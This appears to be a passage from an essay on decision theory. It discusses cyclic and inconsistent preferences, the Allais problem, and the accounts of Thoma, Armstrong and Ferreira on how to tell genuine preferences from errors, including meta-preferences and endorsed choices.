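A renter who compares homes two at a time by counting their advantages will prefer D to C because it is larger and has a shorter commute, E to D because it is larger and closer to nature, and C to E because it has a shorter commute and is closer to nature. Her preferences form a cycle, so an estate agent could keep charging her a fee for each switch.

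Thoma finds arguments from sure losses the most persuasive reason to be consistent. But *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* points out that someone who never exchanges anything also avoids a sure loss to the estate agent, although no fixed ranking of the flats could explain her behaviour.

Even if the renter accepts that she must be consistent, she still has to decide how much time on the train she would trade for more space. Her wishes may not settle this, and several rankings may serve them equally well. The fallacy Thoma identifies is to reason that because people ought to have exact preferences, they must already have them for economists to measure.

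She makes the same point about the Allais problem, where a person can become consistent by adopting either the cautious pair of choices or the bold one. She hypothesises that often no psychological fact settles which pair would better reflect the person's attitude to risk. If she is right, Savage was not mistaken to move to the cautious pair, and neither was any executive who followed MacCrimmon's written argument to the bold one. The experiments don't confirm her hypothesis, because people who have a definite attitude to risk but find it hard to discern would hesitate just as much as people with no definite attitude.

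Thoma remarks that economists could ask people to settle on exact preferences, though this would be impractical on a large scale. A consultation does roughly that. The meaning of the woman's answer depends on how she reached it. She may have come to care more definitely about the likelihood of winning than about the size of the prize, in which case her interests have become clearer and the safe bet now serves them better. But if she picked the safe bet only because she had to pick something, her wishes may be as vague as before, and a friend who gave her the long shot would not have let her down.

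An adviser could try to tell these cases apart by asking the person whether she would be disappointed to receive the other bet. The 1968 student had an answer, because he said he would be happier with Bet B.

Thoma also warns that an economist who needs an exact ranking, and doesn't ask the person, may fill gaps in the person's preferences with his own values. She notes that writers on public policy tend to assume that people really want the healthier food, and that the correction Bleichrodt and his colleagues proposed pushes people towards a neutral attitude to risk. There may be good reasons for both, but the person's own preferences are not among them. An adviser who corrects a client with no settled preference also interferes in her decision without making her better off by her own standards.

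### Preferences about one's own preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who wants to specify human values for an AI system, looks for the missing guidance in people's preferences about their own preferences, or meta-preferences. He begins with a standard example of circular preferences, in which someone would rather be in Berkeley than San Francisco, in San Jose than Berkeley, and in San Francisco than San Jose. Such a person may have nothing to correct, even though they seem bound to waste a lot of money on taxis. If they live in Berkeley, work in San Francisco and like to spend weekends in San Jose, they have good reason to keep travelling between the three.

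Preferences that seem circular stop being so once the description of each option includes the day of the week. Almost any changing preference can pass as consistent, since one can add the time, the mood or the circumstances to any description. Armstrong concludes that we cannot use consistency to identify which preferences are genuine. We have to decide which of a person's preferences count before we can judge her inconsistent.

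He illustrates the decision with a person who wants a certain amount of company in an average week. One could classify this desire in three ways:

- **An error.** She either wants company or doesn't, so someone should tidy up the desire into one or the other.
- **A genuine preference.** She wants a certain average, and there is nothing wrong with that.
- **A side effect.** She really wants something else, such as a feeling of connection, and would lose nothing if she could get it without the company.

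Desires can be classified as errors, genuine preferences or side effects, and overusing any of these classes misrepresents what the person wants. If too many desires count as errors, she has no preferences left. If too many count as genuine, every passing mood becomes a deep commitment. If too many count as side effects, her preferences are reduced to a few simple quantities, and she might give up all her friends for a steady supply of delicious food.

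Armstrong thinks a person's meta-preferences should decide whether an inconsistency is a mistake. His favourite film, for example, depends on his mood. He would like more control over his moods and might get rid of some very negative ones, but he doesn't want to stop having moods. He therefore has no reason to regard his changing taste in films as a mistake.

The woman might take the same attitude to her bets. Perhaps she likes to dream about $40 while she owns the long shot, and likes to win when she plays. If she is happy to be like that, she doesn't need to resolve the gap between her prices and her choice. If she dislikes being swayed by big prizes, she has a reason of her own to lower her price. The explanation about overpricing would then have helped her do what she already wanted, while the explanation about neglected prizes would have led her away from it.

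Meta-preferences may be no more stable than the preferences they are supposed to sort out. Špecián suspects that people who confirm having sensible long-term preferences may be saying what sounds respectable. Bayle and colleagues' participants were also ready to accept both a rule and its opposite, which is another reason for doubt. The woman's opinion about big prizes could also depend on which explanation she has just heard.

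Still, her opinion is probably a better guide than her adviser's guess, and an experimenter can check it. Before showing her any conflict in her answers, he could ask how she wants to make such decisions, then compare her reply with those of people who have heard different explanations. Many people will have no view on how they ought to price a bet, and for them this approach doesn't settle whether the revised answers are their own preferences.

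### Limiting how far the questions change her

Armstrong is also concerned that a questioner might change a person's values while trying to learn them. *One-step hypothetical preferences* therefore considers only how she would react to a single short prompt, such as a friend's question or an email, if it were the first such prompt in a brief period, perhaps a week. The prompt may raise something new to her, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. But the method excludes what she would think if she were cleverer or had been led through a long argument.

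Armstrong expects the answers to vary with phrasing and timing, and he treats the pattern of variation as information about the person. When a reader asked whether such questions reveal hidden preferences or force people to choose, he replied that they do a bit of both.

A limit of one short prompt is nearly the opposite of what some experimenters did. Benjamin and colleagues took students through several rounds of revision, and Lichtenstein pressed her student hard. Each extra round gives a person more time to understand the conflict, but also gives the questioner more opportunity to influence the answer. A single prompt makes sense for a simple conflict between two bets, but it would not be enough for people who need several examples to see what independence requires.

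Armstrong's method would record that the woman favours the safe bet after one explanation and the long shot after the other. Both facts are about her and they are compatible, but a friend who knows both still doesn't know which bet to buy.

### Whether she stands by the answer

Ferreira offers a way to decide which changes a person should welcome. He defines a mistake as an action that the person herself judges to be mistaken, and he counts a preference she approves of as her own even if it is impulsive or inconsistent with her other choices.

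Suppose a man buys an ice cream on impulse and breaks his diet. If he decides afterwards that the diet never reflected who he wanted to be, the ice cream was not a mistake. Someone who puts present pleasures ahead of future ones may also want to live that way. A smoker who wishes she didn't want cigarettes is different, because she doesn't identify with the preference she acts on.

The same distinction applies to changes of preference. A man who enjoys meat may come to disapprove of eating it and become a vegetarian. He endorses the change, though his earlier meat-eating need not have been an error of reasoning. The same reasoning applies to the students in the retirement study who said that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. On Ferreira's account, whether they were glad of the change matters more than whether they had held the new preference from the start.

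By this criterion, the 1968 student made no mistake, since he stood by both his choice and his price.

In a later paper, *Which choices merit deference?*, Ferreira (2022) proposes relying on "confirmed choices", which are choices that people say they would want themselves to repeat when someone evaluates their welfare. An experimenter could check for this by adding a single question to a consultation. The answer might distinguish a bettor who lowered his price to satisfy the interviewer from one who was glad to have noticed the problem.

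But people approve of their answers very easily, as the choice-blindness experiment with swapped photographs showed. The woman would probably endorse the safe bet if asked right after settling on it, and she would have endorsed the long shot just as readily after the other explanation.

The adviser could test her approval more strictly by waiting a week, presenting the explanation she did not hear, and telling her that it leads some people to the opposite answer. If she still wants to keep the safe bet, a friend has good reason to buy it for her, even if she had no preference between the bets before the first conversation. If she now wants the long shot, her first revision depended on which half of the case her adviser chose to present.
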